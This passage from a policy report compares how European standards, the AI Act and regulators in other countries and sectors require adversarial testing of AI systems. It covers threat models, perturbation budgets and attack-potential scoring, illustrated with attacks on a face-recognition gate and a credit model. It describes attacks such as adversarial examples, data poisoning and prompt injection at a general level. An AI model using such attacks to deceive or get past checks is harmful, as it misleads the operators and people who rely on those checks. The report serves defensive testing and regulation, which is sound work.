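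Without such an allowance, the standard would either exclude whole types of system or include only techniques that work for all of them. The word "reasonably" is hard to apply, because a technique may be unattainable either because nobody has invented a version for that type of model or because the provider would rather not pay for it. The draft's principle clearly covers the first case, but it covers the second only up to a point. For example, a provider would have a weak case for calling attacks that use full knowledge of the model too expensive if free software could run them overnight.

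It is also unclear how far the allowance applies to clause 11. The draft defines a "measure" as an action that addresses a risk or ensures compliance with requirements. A test could count as the second kind of action, so a provider could replace one kind of test with another. Replacing a test with a defence would be harder to justify, because the defence's effect would remain unknown.

### ETSI's baseline standard

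ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, adopted a standard on AI security, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applies to AI systems whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk. It sets requirements for "developers", who will often be providers under the Act, and "system operators", who will often be deployers. An operator that changes a system can also become a provider.

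In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most of the testing provisions are in Principle 9, and the advice on updates is in Principle 11.

| Task | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure that everything released has gone through testing as part of a security assessment | Developer | Shall |
| Test before deployment, with the developer's support | Operator | Shall |
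| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Both | Should |
| Share test findings with operators | Developer | Should |
| Check that outputs do not let others reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data | Developer | Should |
| Check that outputs do not give others unintended influence over the system | Developer | Should |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Developer | Should |

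The ETSI standard adds a duty for operators to test, whereas Article 9 of the Act places testing on the provider. Under the standard, a bank that buys a credit model would test it in its own setting, with its own checks in place. Under Principle 7, developers and operators also "shall" re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so a company building recruitment software on someone else's language model could not rely on the supplier's results alone.

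Some of the recommendations are weaker than they need to be. A developer can meet every "shall" in Principle 9 while using only its own staff for testing and keeping the detailed findings private. Article 13 of the Act would still require the provider of a high-risk system to tell customers the level of cybersecurity it had tested. Principle 9 also does not specify any attack, metric or pass mark. A separate provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but it sets no required level of resistance.

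ETSI's vocabulary also differs from that of the CEN-CENELEC draft. ETSI uses "adversarial attack" for an attack that relies on "specially crafted inputs" to cause errors, and doesn't require the change to be small. It treats data poisoning as one type of adversarial attack, while the CEN-CENELEC draft puts poisoning tests under a separate heading. A contract that specifies only "adversarial testing" could therefore mean different work depending on which standard the parties have in mind.

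EN 304 223 is a European standard from ETSI, but that does not make it a harmonised standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But the Commission addressed its request for standards under the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC. EN 304 223 lists the Act only as background reading and, unlike prEN 18282, has no annex linking its provisions to the Act's articles. Complying with EN 304 223 is useful evidence of good practice, but it would create a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal for that purpose.

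A companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against EN 304 223. Principle 9 sets no level of resistance, so any such level would have to come from the companion document or the developer.

### Who carries out the assessment

A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before it can go on the EU market. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, determines who carries out the assessment.

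For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that the way it designed the system matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the test results before the system goes on sale, although an authority can demand them later.

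A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, that has fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" that take the place of missing standards. A face-recognition company may therefore need prEN 18282 to be cited in order to avoid an outside check, while a credit-scoring company can assess itself with or without the standard.

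When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body can ask for further tests after reading the provider's reports, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can gain access to the trained model, including its parameters, which would let it run attacks that use full knowledge of the model.

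Manufacturers of regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards covering all the AI Act's requirements.

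The case for self-assessment is mainly practical. The provider knows its system best, and sending every recruitment tool in Europe to an outside body would take many assessors. But self-assessment lets one company choose the attacks, set the pass mark and grade the result. The Act limits the scope for abuse by requiring thresholds to be set before testing and reports to be signed and dated afterwards. Neither rule helps much when a provider sincerely believes that a weak set of attacks is adequate. An independent tester might notice the weakness, but for credit and recruitment systems the Act does not require independent testing and ETSI only recommends it.

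### Retesting and continuous assessment

A conformity assessment covers one version of a system, and most systems change. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A lender that expects to retrain its model every quarter therefore has good reason to describe the retraining in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass.

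A far more frequent cycle appears in a second ETSI document, TS 104 008. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes a method in which software repeatedly checks a system against fixed thresholds. It has six steps, numbered from zero:

- **A0, scoping.** The organisation collects every requirement that applies to the system. Where they conflict, law outranks harmonised standards, which outrank industry practice and internal policy.
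- **A1, operationalisation.** It translates each requirement into something measurable, with a metric, a threshold, a method and a frequency, and stores the result in a file that software can read. It must justify each threshold by the system's intended use and setting.
- **A2, evidence.** Software collects logs, model parameters, data samples and test results, and calculates the metrics.
- **A3, analysis.** Software compares the metrics with the thresholds and flags any deviation.
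- **A4, reporting.** A report links each result to the requirement behind it and updates the system's conformity status.
- **A5, follow-up.** The provider corrects any problems, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

For a credit model, step A1 might require that a given set of attacks turn no more than 2% of refused applications into approvals. Every deployment of a new model starts a cycle, and a scheduled date or a warning sign, such as a fall in performance or a security anomaly, can also start one. The system receives or keeps its conformity status if the results meet the thresholds; otherwise, the status must be revoked or adjusted.

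The provider can then review the report and record the status itself, as a self-assessment, or an outside body can receive the report and the evidence and reach its own conclusion, as a third-party assessment. Either result can support a certificate, and ETSI imagines a "living certificate" that a certification body's software could renew or withdraw based on live data. A provider can also use the status of another company's component as an input, which would suit a product built on someone else's language model.

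The Act does not require any of this. ETSI presents the method as a way to meet the Act's intent and expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

The method would work well for catching a new version that is weaker than the last. Quarterly retraining can undo a defence without anyone noticing, and an automatic test on each new version is an easy way to find out. The method is less suited to attackers who learn, unless someone keeps updating the attacks in step A2. Security anomalies can trigger a new cycle, but a successful false application may not look anomalous. The specification's two worked examples concern accidental leaks of personal data and changes in the data behind sales forecasts, so they offer little help with such attacks.

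Two of its rules deserve wider use in adversarial testing. Organisations must identify known sources of uncertainty in their measurements, including randomness in the system and the tools. If a testing tool contains AI, they must include that AI in the uncertainty assessment. This matters when one language model generates attacks on another, because two runs of the same test can give different results.

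Although the specification calls independence a fundamental requirement, on the self-assessment path the company audits itself. Automatic thresholds remove some discretion from the later steps, but the company can still choose lenient metrics in step A1.

### The case for context-specific standards

Both prEN 18282 and the ETSI documents are "horizontal", meaning they apply across sectors and types of AI. Tamponi and colleagues argue that horizontal standards alone cannot specify robustness, because what counts as robust depends on the use, the data and the type of model. They say an assessor must first ask which aspect of performance should stay stable, and then which disturbances it should withstand. Resistance to attack, for example, is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecasting model.

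They illustrate the point with two published studies of medical image classifiers, both using convolutional neural networks, a common design for images. In one, researchers ran six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, on a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams compared the same accuracy measure before and after the disturbance, but the first disturbance was a deliberate attack and the second was a change in where the images came from.

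This is good evidence that "robustness testing" can refer to very different tests, but weaker evidence that the two systems needed different ones. An attacker could also alter a chest X-ray, and a kidney classifier will have to handle images from unfamiliar scanners and patients. The kidney study also took its training and test images from different sources. The teams may have been interested in different questions, in which case a demanding horizontal standard would have required each of them to run both kinds of test.

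The Commission has given conflicting instructions. Its formal request for standards asks for concrete, verifiable specifications, with at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from, and allows for specifications by sector. In a report, its Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, but expects these to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

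Under a proposed layered system, horizontal standards would set common principles and terms, and domain standards would list the disturbances relevant to each field. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods to it between official updates.

Tamponi and colleagues focused on robustness standards and wrote before prEN 18282 came out, but much of their complaint also applies to this draft. Under Clause 6, the provider has to describe its circumstances. The provider must then work out largely for itself which attacks those circumstances call for, with only a short clause on testing to help. A domain standard for credit scoring could at least list the features that applicants control and the false claims that lenders see most often.

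However, the general standards are already more than a year late, and adding a layer of standards for each sector would take even longer. Providers might also fill a shared repository with tests that their own products pass. For adversarial testing, the repository is still the most attractive part of the proposal, because attacks change much faster than standards do.

### What practitioners expect of an audit

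A standard also needs to specify what the people checking the tests should look for. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish a test, which records how a system behaves under certain conditions, from an audit, which judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim. The claim has to be specific enough to audit, such as "the listed attacks turn fewer than 2% of refused applications into approvals" rather than "the model is robust".

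The researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and drew from them 43 requirements that any audit of AI robustness should meet. Between July and August 2026, they invited 1,720 practitioners found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They received 143 replies, a response rate of about 8%, and kept 128.

Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of all ratings. Every requirement won a clear majority, from 72% for giving stakeholders a say in proportion to the risk up to 88% for tools that work with a system's existing infrastructure. Several results bear on the choices that standards bodies face:

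| An audit should... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the assessment to the field of use | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Repeat the assessment continuously or when something triggers it | 84% | 9% | 8% |
| Use standardised metrics | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| Stress-test the model | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Include independent review | 76% | 20% | 4% |

Most respondents apparently saw no contradiction between common metrics and adaptation to each field, which fits the layered approach. But standardised metrics drew the most disagreement of all 43 requirements. In written comments, some respondents supported common terms and reporting but warned against forcing everyone to use the same tools. One cautioned against a full reassessment after every minor change.

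The high agreement is limited evidence for the requirements, because every item described something that sounds desirable and respondents did not have to choose between items or consider what each would cost. The sample was also young and fairly inexperienced: about 57% were aged 18 to 24, about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Only 22 of the 128 respondents were in Europe. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what notified bodies or regulators would accept, and no one has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

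The written comments may be more useful than the ratings. Two respondents pointed out that the list omitted components from outside suppliers, such as a language model that a company can use but not inspect. Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement in response. Auditors should identify these components, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how the lack of access limits the audit's conclusion.

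## What other jurisdictions and sector regulators require

The European rules mostly let the provider choose which attacks to test. Car and bank regulators have had longer to decide how far to rely on a company to attack its own product, and they rely on it less. But their rules cover security in general and apply to AI only as software. AI-specific rules outside Europe mostly require less, and several only recommend testing.

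### Cars

The AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to their own product laws. The main one for security is *UN Regulation No. 155*, which the EU, Britain, Japan and others apply. The current text (UNECE, 2025) covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit (a small on-board computer).

A manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management, valid for at most three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. Before a vehicle type is approved, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its defences. The approval authority or its technical service then also tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, sampling mainly from the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer's own tests were inadequate, the authority must refuse approval. Relying on the manufacturer's ratings is a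 weakness, because a threat wrongly rated as low could be missed by both the manufacturer's tests and the authority's.

The application must describe the tests and their results, and the authority must keep it for at least ten years after production ends. At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report new attacks and confirm that its defences still work. These requirements are much more concrete than the AI Act's requirement that systems perform "consistently".

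An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including false satellite-navigation signals, tampered software updates, malicious devices in the diagnostic port and interference with sensors. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or data poisoning. The regulation can still be read to cover an attack in which stickers on a stop sign make a car's camera read it as a speed limit, because the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" and the annex lists interference with sensors. A manufacturer could argue otherwise, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components" and the stickers touch no component. The broader reading suits a safety rule better, but a manufacturer that tested only its networks and ports would still have covered most of the list.

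The regulation sets no pass marks. Each authority must instead upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database before it grants its first approval, so other authorities can see whether its standards are lenient. They have 14 days to comment, and a UN working party settles disputes the authorities cannot resolve themselves.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. A company that supplies the camera's recognition model cannot get approval for the model alone. The manufacturer has to identify the risks that suppliers bring and pass security requirements down to them, so its contracts need to give it enough access to test the model. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists proposals from early 2026, but they concern vehicles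 that a second company converts or completes and would not fill the gap on AI.

Published research offers little help with the newest components. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that applied language models to transport and found that only one included even a partial vulnerability assessment. Most of the studies described research prototypes for tasks such as forecasting traffic, so the result is weak evidence of what carmakers do in private.

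### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to manufacturers of "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker could exploit. The manufacturer must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and a list of the device's software components.

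The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the tests themselves in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. But the FDA also decides whether many of these devices can go on sale, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it.

The guidance recommends testing the defences against each threat the manufacturer has identified. It also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which people try to find and exploit weaknesses. A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. The manufacturer should justify any decision to leave a problem unfixed and, if an outside firm did the testing,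 submit the firm's original report.

A report of "no critical findings" would be reassuring after two months of attacks by independent specialists, but not after two days of attacks by a medical device's own developers. The FDA recommends further tests at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

The guidance also explains why a fault that is acceptable in ordinary use may be unacceptable in a security test. If doctors would trigger a software fault only rarely, the manufacturer might reasonably accept it. But an attacker can look for the trigger and then cause the fault continuously. The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples.

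The FDA published separate draft guidance for AI in January 2025. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, model theft and leaks of training data as risks. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests address the risks to the model. The tests should include "at minimum" fuzz testing and penetration testing.

This minimum is poorly suited to testing for model evasion. Fuzz testing is good at finding inputs that crash a program, but a chest X-ray subtly altered to hide a tumour is a valid image, and the software will process it normally. Penetration testers could spend weeks breaking into a hospital network without attacking the model. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests and learn nothing about evasion. The request for an explanation should expose this gap if the reviewer follows up on the answer.

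The FDA has not yet finalized the draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, and plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with questions about how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

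### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's AI Act, singles out sensitive uses. The Korean Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The Act's "high-impact" areas include recruitment, loan screening, medical devices, transport and biometrics in criminal investigations. The government can add areas by decree, according to CSET's partial translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

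The duties for these systems are mostly about process. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists a plan to protect users, a mechanism for human intervention, and records of what the company did to secure safety and trust. Attack results would fit in those records, but a company could fill them with other material instead. Further safety obligations apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Few credit models will come near that threshold, even if they are easy to fool.

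The South Korean package includes red-teaming only as good practice in a guideline. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, guidelines rank below the Act, the Decree and the ministry's notices. The guideline therefore encourages a recruitment company in Seoul, for example, to red-team its own system but does not require it to.

China sets numerical thresholds for testing public generative AI services. Under TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Such standards are formally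 voluntary, but they matter in practice because providers of public chatbots must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

The 2024 document also tells providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, but its pass marks are closer to a measure of ordinary accuracy than of accuracy under attack. Unless the question bank includes deliberate attacks, a model could score 90% and still comply whenever a user adds one particular sentence to a forbidden request.

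### US states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems and required annual impact assessments. It also offered a defence in court to companies that discovered and cured a violation, including through adversarial testing.

The Act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps transparency, disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI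 delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). These duties may help honest applicants learn why a lender refused them a loan, but they give the lender no particular reason to test whether a dishonest applicant could get one.

Texas still offers a defence of the kind that Colorado abandoned. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, expressly including adversarial and red-team testing. This could encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise prefer not to know about. But most violations of the Act are forbidden uses of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. Being easy to manipulate is not in itself a violation, so a company does not need the defence if testing shows that its credit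 model has this weakness.

### NIST's account of what defences can do

The standards agency NIST has no power to make companies test anything. Its taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al., 2025) is voluntary guidance with no pass marks. It is still useful to regulators, partly because it gives them shared names for attacks and partly because Vassilev and colleagues are frank about how poorly many defences work.

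Vassilev and colleagues single out three types of defence against evasion that have held up, while many others looked strong only until someone tried a better attack. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs. Randomised smoothing combines the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. Formal verification proves that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the answer. All three have drawbacks, which can include lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and much more computing.

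The report's advice on prompt injection is more pessimistic. Designers may have to assume that an attack can succeed whenever a language model reads text from an untrusted source, and limit what the system can do accordingly. A recruitment tool that followed this advice would not let the model that reads CVs send job offers.

This means regulators cannot realistically require most systems to be immune to attack. It also makes a list of installed defences weak evidence of security, since newer attacks may already defeat them.

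### Licensed attacks on banks

Some EU financial firms have to let people attack them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires "threat-led penetration testing" from firms that the authorities select, largely for their importance to the financial system and their exposure to technology risk. The normal interval is at least once every three years. Article 26 and a 2025 delegated regulation set out the procedure:

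1. Scoping. The firm identifies its critical or important functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them, including those it has outsourced. It proposes which functions to test, and the authority has to approve the scope.
2. Threat intelligence. Specialists from outside the firm study who might realistically attack it and how, and turn this into scenarios.
3. Live test. Testers attack the real production systems for at least twelve weeks. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems do not.
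4. Remediation. The attackers and defenders write reports and go back over the attack together. The firm then draws up a plan to fix what they found.
5. Attestation. The firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, the plan, and documents proving that it followed the rules. The authority attests that the test met the requirements, which allows authorities in other member states to recognise it.

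A bank can receive the attestation even if its testers reached every target, so it has less to fear from a difficult test. A provider under the AI Act has to meet its own thresholds, so it has more reason to choose weak attacks. DORA also limits the use of friendly testers. The largest banks must hire external testers, and firms that use their own staff must bring in external testers for every third test.

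Much of the preparation would work well for AI models. If the test were scoped by function, a lender would test its whole process for deciding who gets a loan, not just the model. Its fraud department could supply the threat intelligence, since it knows which false claims applicants make. Keeping the test secret from loan officers would show whether they notice suspicious applications.

The live test is harder to replicate because fictitious applicants who succeed could receive real money, and their records could end up in the training data for the next model. Running the attacks on a separate copy of the system avoids both problems but doesn't test the staff.

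Finding one route into a payment system is serious, even if it takes the testers ten weeks. But a credit model will almost always accept some false application, so the lender needs to know how often such applications succeed and how much they cost the applicant. Measuring this takes thousands of attempts. Software can make that many on a copy of the model in an afternoon, but a small team working through a few scenarios cannot.

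Repairs to a model are also less certain than repairs to a server. A bank can close an exposed server and check that it is closed, but a lender that retrains its model to resist one pattern of false income may leave a slightly different pattern just as effective, so it has to search again after every repair. The three-year interval would also be far too long, because a lender that retrains every quarter would go through twelve versions between tests.

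### A test, an outcome or a process

| Rule | Binding in late 2026? | Tests it names | Who tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicles) | Yes | No specific test, but testing must be "sufficient" | Manufacturer, then authority | Tests and results, kept for 10 years after production ends |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance (medical devices) | No, but it supports a binding statute | Fuzz, penetration and other security tests | Manufacturer or outside firm | Full test reports |
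| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Fuzz and penetration tests | Manufacturer or outside firm | Explanation of how the tests suit the model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (high-impact AI) | Yes | Red-teaming, in a guideline only | Company, if it chooses | Records of safety measures |
| China's generative AI standards | Formally voluntary | Question banks with pass marks | Provider or outside assessor | Assessment report |
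| Texas AI law | Yes | Adversarial testing, as part of a defence | Company, if it chooses | Proof of how it found the violation |
| NIST taxonomy | No | None required | Left open | None required |
| DORA (selected financial firms) | Yes | Threat-led penetration test | Outsiders, or staff within limits | Findings, repair plan and proof of proper conduct |

DORA specifies which test must be run, so an inspector can easily check that it took place. But specifying a test helps only if the test suits the weakness it is meant to find, and the FDA's draft minimum for AI shows that a test can look sensible and still fail to find it.

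China's pass marks and Article 15 of the AI Act both require an outcome. A pass mark such as 90% is simple to enforce, but a company can train its model on the kinds of question in the test bank. The "appropriate" level in Article 15 is harder to game this way, but the company and the inspector may disagree about what it is. Given the limits of defences that NIST describes, a regulator can reasonably require that attacks rarely succeed, or that they take more resources than they are worth to the attacker, but for most systems it cannot require that none succeed.

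South Korea's Act mainly requires a process, as does the management certificate under Regulation 155. A process requirement works better against attackers who learn, because the process can include a fresh search for attacks every year. But a company could follow every step without seriously attacking its model. Regulation 155 reduces that risk by having the authority test a vehicle before approving it. The AI Act has no equivalent for credit scoring or recruitment.

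## Defining the attacker a system must withstand

Most of the rules described so far require a system to resist attack without specifying the attacker. Nobody can test the claim that a credit model is secure until someone does specify the attacker. Every system fails if the attacker may do anything, including rewrite the model's parameters, and every system passes if the provider can dismiss each successful attack as one that no real person would try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that academic defences proposed without a threat model are often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

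A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The draft standard prEN 18282 has a heading (clause 11.5.4) for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but a test plan needs the other parts too. They might look like this for two people trying to cheat the same lender:

| Part | Applicant acting alone | Dishonest broker with many clients |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Turn one refusal into an approval | Get as many approvals as possible |
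| Knowledge | Advice from the web | Records of hundreds of past decisions |
| Access | The application form | The form, and perhaps a contact in the bank |
| Permitted changes | Stated income, loan purpose, card balances | The same, plus forged payslips |
| Queries | One or two, answered yes or no | Hundreds, some answered with an interest rate |
| Computing budget | A phone | A rented server |

A model could easily withstand the applicant and fail against the broker.

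The attacker's goal determines what the tester counts. Someone trying to cheat a lending system wants wrongful approvals, so a test that counts every changed decision would mix in wrongful refusals that are irrelevant to the attack. The number of queries matters because many attacks work by trial and error. The system's response matters too, because a loan broker can learn much more about the score from an interest rate than from a plain refusal.

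Real query limits rarely match those assumed in research. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 37% said outsiders could not query their model at all, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range needed by most of the published black-box attacks that the paper compared.

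The assumed computing budget should reflect what a real attacker could obtain, which may be more than the tester used. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a model more robust.

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not refute a defence, because its designers never claimed it would stop that attack. That is fair in research, but a provider under the AI Act can't rely on it to the same extent. If the provider's threat model leaves out foreseeable attackers, its claim about the system may be true even though the system breaches Article 15.

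### How far the attacker may change an input

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, a number *ε* that the distance between the original input *x* and the altered input *x′* must not exceed. Two measures of distance are common:

- **L-infinity norm:** the largest change to any single value, max |*x′ᵢ − xᵢ*|
- **L2 norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √Σ(*x′ᵢ − xᵢ*)²

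A greyscale photograph has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. One attacker shifts all 10,000 pixels by 0.03, which few people would notice. The L-infinity distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is √(10,000 × 0.03²) = 3. Another attacker puts a patch over a square of 20 by 20 pixels, changing each of those 400 pixels by 0.5. The L-infinity distance is then 0.5 and the L2 distance is √(400 × 0.5²) = 10.

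A test with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 would cover precise shifts of every pixel but exclude stickers, which are much easier to apply to a real object. Raising the budget to 0.5 would not help, because the attacker could then turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, which no model could recognise. A threat model for patches should instead limit their size and position and leave the brightness free.

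Once the attacker's budget is set, a tester can measure how often attacks within it make the model fail. Alternatively, the tester can search for the smallest change to each input that makes the model fail, and report the average or median size of those changes. Either number could be the metric that Article 9 requires providers to choose in advance.

Distances fit loan applications even less well. In their credit experiments, Niewzwaag and colleagues used an L-infinity budget that limited the change in each feature to 0.1. But an applicant cannot alter an old default, can choose any loan purpose, and can overstate income only as far as the lender's checks allow. A single *ε* cannot represent these differences, so the threat model has to list the fields and state a limit for each.

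Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum. They argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. This is plausible for images, where one attacker may control every pixel, but doubtful for credit. If a credit model fails only when someone slightly alters the default record, the norm-based test has found a weakness that no applicant can exploit.

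### Scoring the attacker's effort

Evaluators of smart cards and other security products compare attackers by "attack potential", a score for the effort that an attack takes. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluators' manual for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is a free edition with the same content, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024). The evaluator adds up points for five factors:

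| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack impossible) |
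| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

An attack with a total of 0 to 9 points needs only basic attack potential. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). A product can claim resistance at a given level only if every successful attack needs attack potential above that level. If one attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product can claim moderate resistance at most.

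The manual states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. The factors can also substitute for one another, since an expert may do in a day what takes a beginner a month. The basic model doesn't account for luck, so an attack that works one time in fifty can score the same as one that always works.

### A worked example: the face-recognition gate

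Suppose a walk-through gate at a laboratory compares every face with a database of employees and opens when it finds a match. An intruder could wear a nylon mask printed with an employee's face. Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026), a Polish news report, describes findings from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that such masks can mislead advanced biometric systems. The intruder could also use the gate's own model to compute a pattern for a pair of glasses that makes the gate mistake the wearer for an employee.

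Both attacks are assumed to work. The scores below are illustrative judgements, and another evaluator's totals could each differ by several points. The last column shows the scores for the glasses after someone has published the model and working attack code.

| Factor | Printed mask | Glasses, stolen model | Glasses, published model and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks: 2 | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
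| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **3 (basic)** | **25 (beyond high)** | **9 (basic)** |

The mask alone makes the gate fail at every level. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) argues that a reasonable attacker takes the easiest route and reconsiders the others once a defence blocks it. The glasses therefore start to matter when the provider adds a check that detects nylon.

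At that point, the result depends on which attacker the evaluator assumes. With the same gate and the same glasses, the gate qualifies for the highest level of resistance if the attacker has to steal the model and develop the attack, but not even for the lowest if the attacker can download both.

The surroundings also affect which attacks are feasible. A guard beside the gate would stop a person in a printed mask, so that attack's window of opportunity becomes "none". The guard might still let through a person in odd glasses.

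The car industry has a similar problem. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined a version of the table given as an example in a car-security standard. They scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's check on its own software. The same attack on the same unprotected computer could receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone had already published the method and whether the attacker owned the car or had to tamper with a stranger's.

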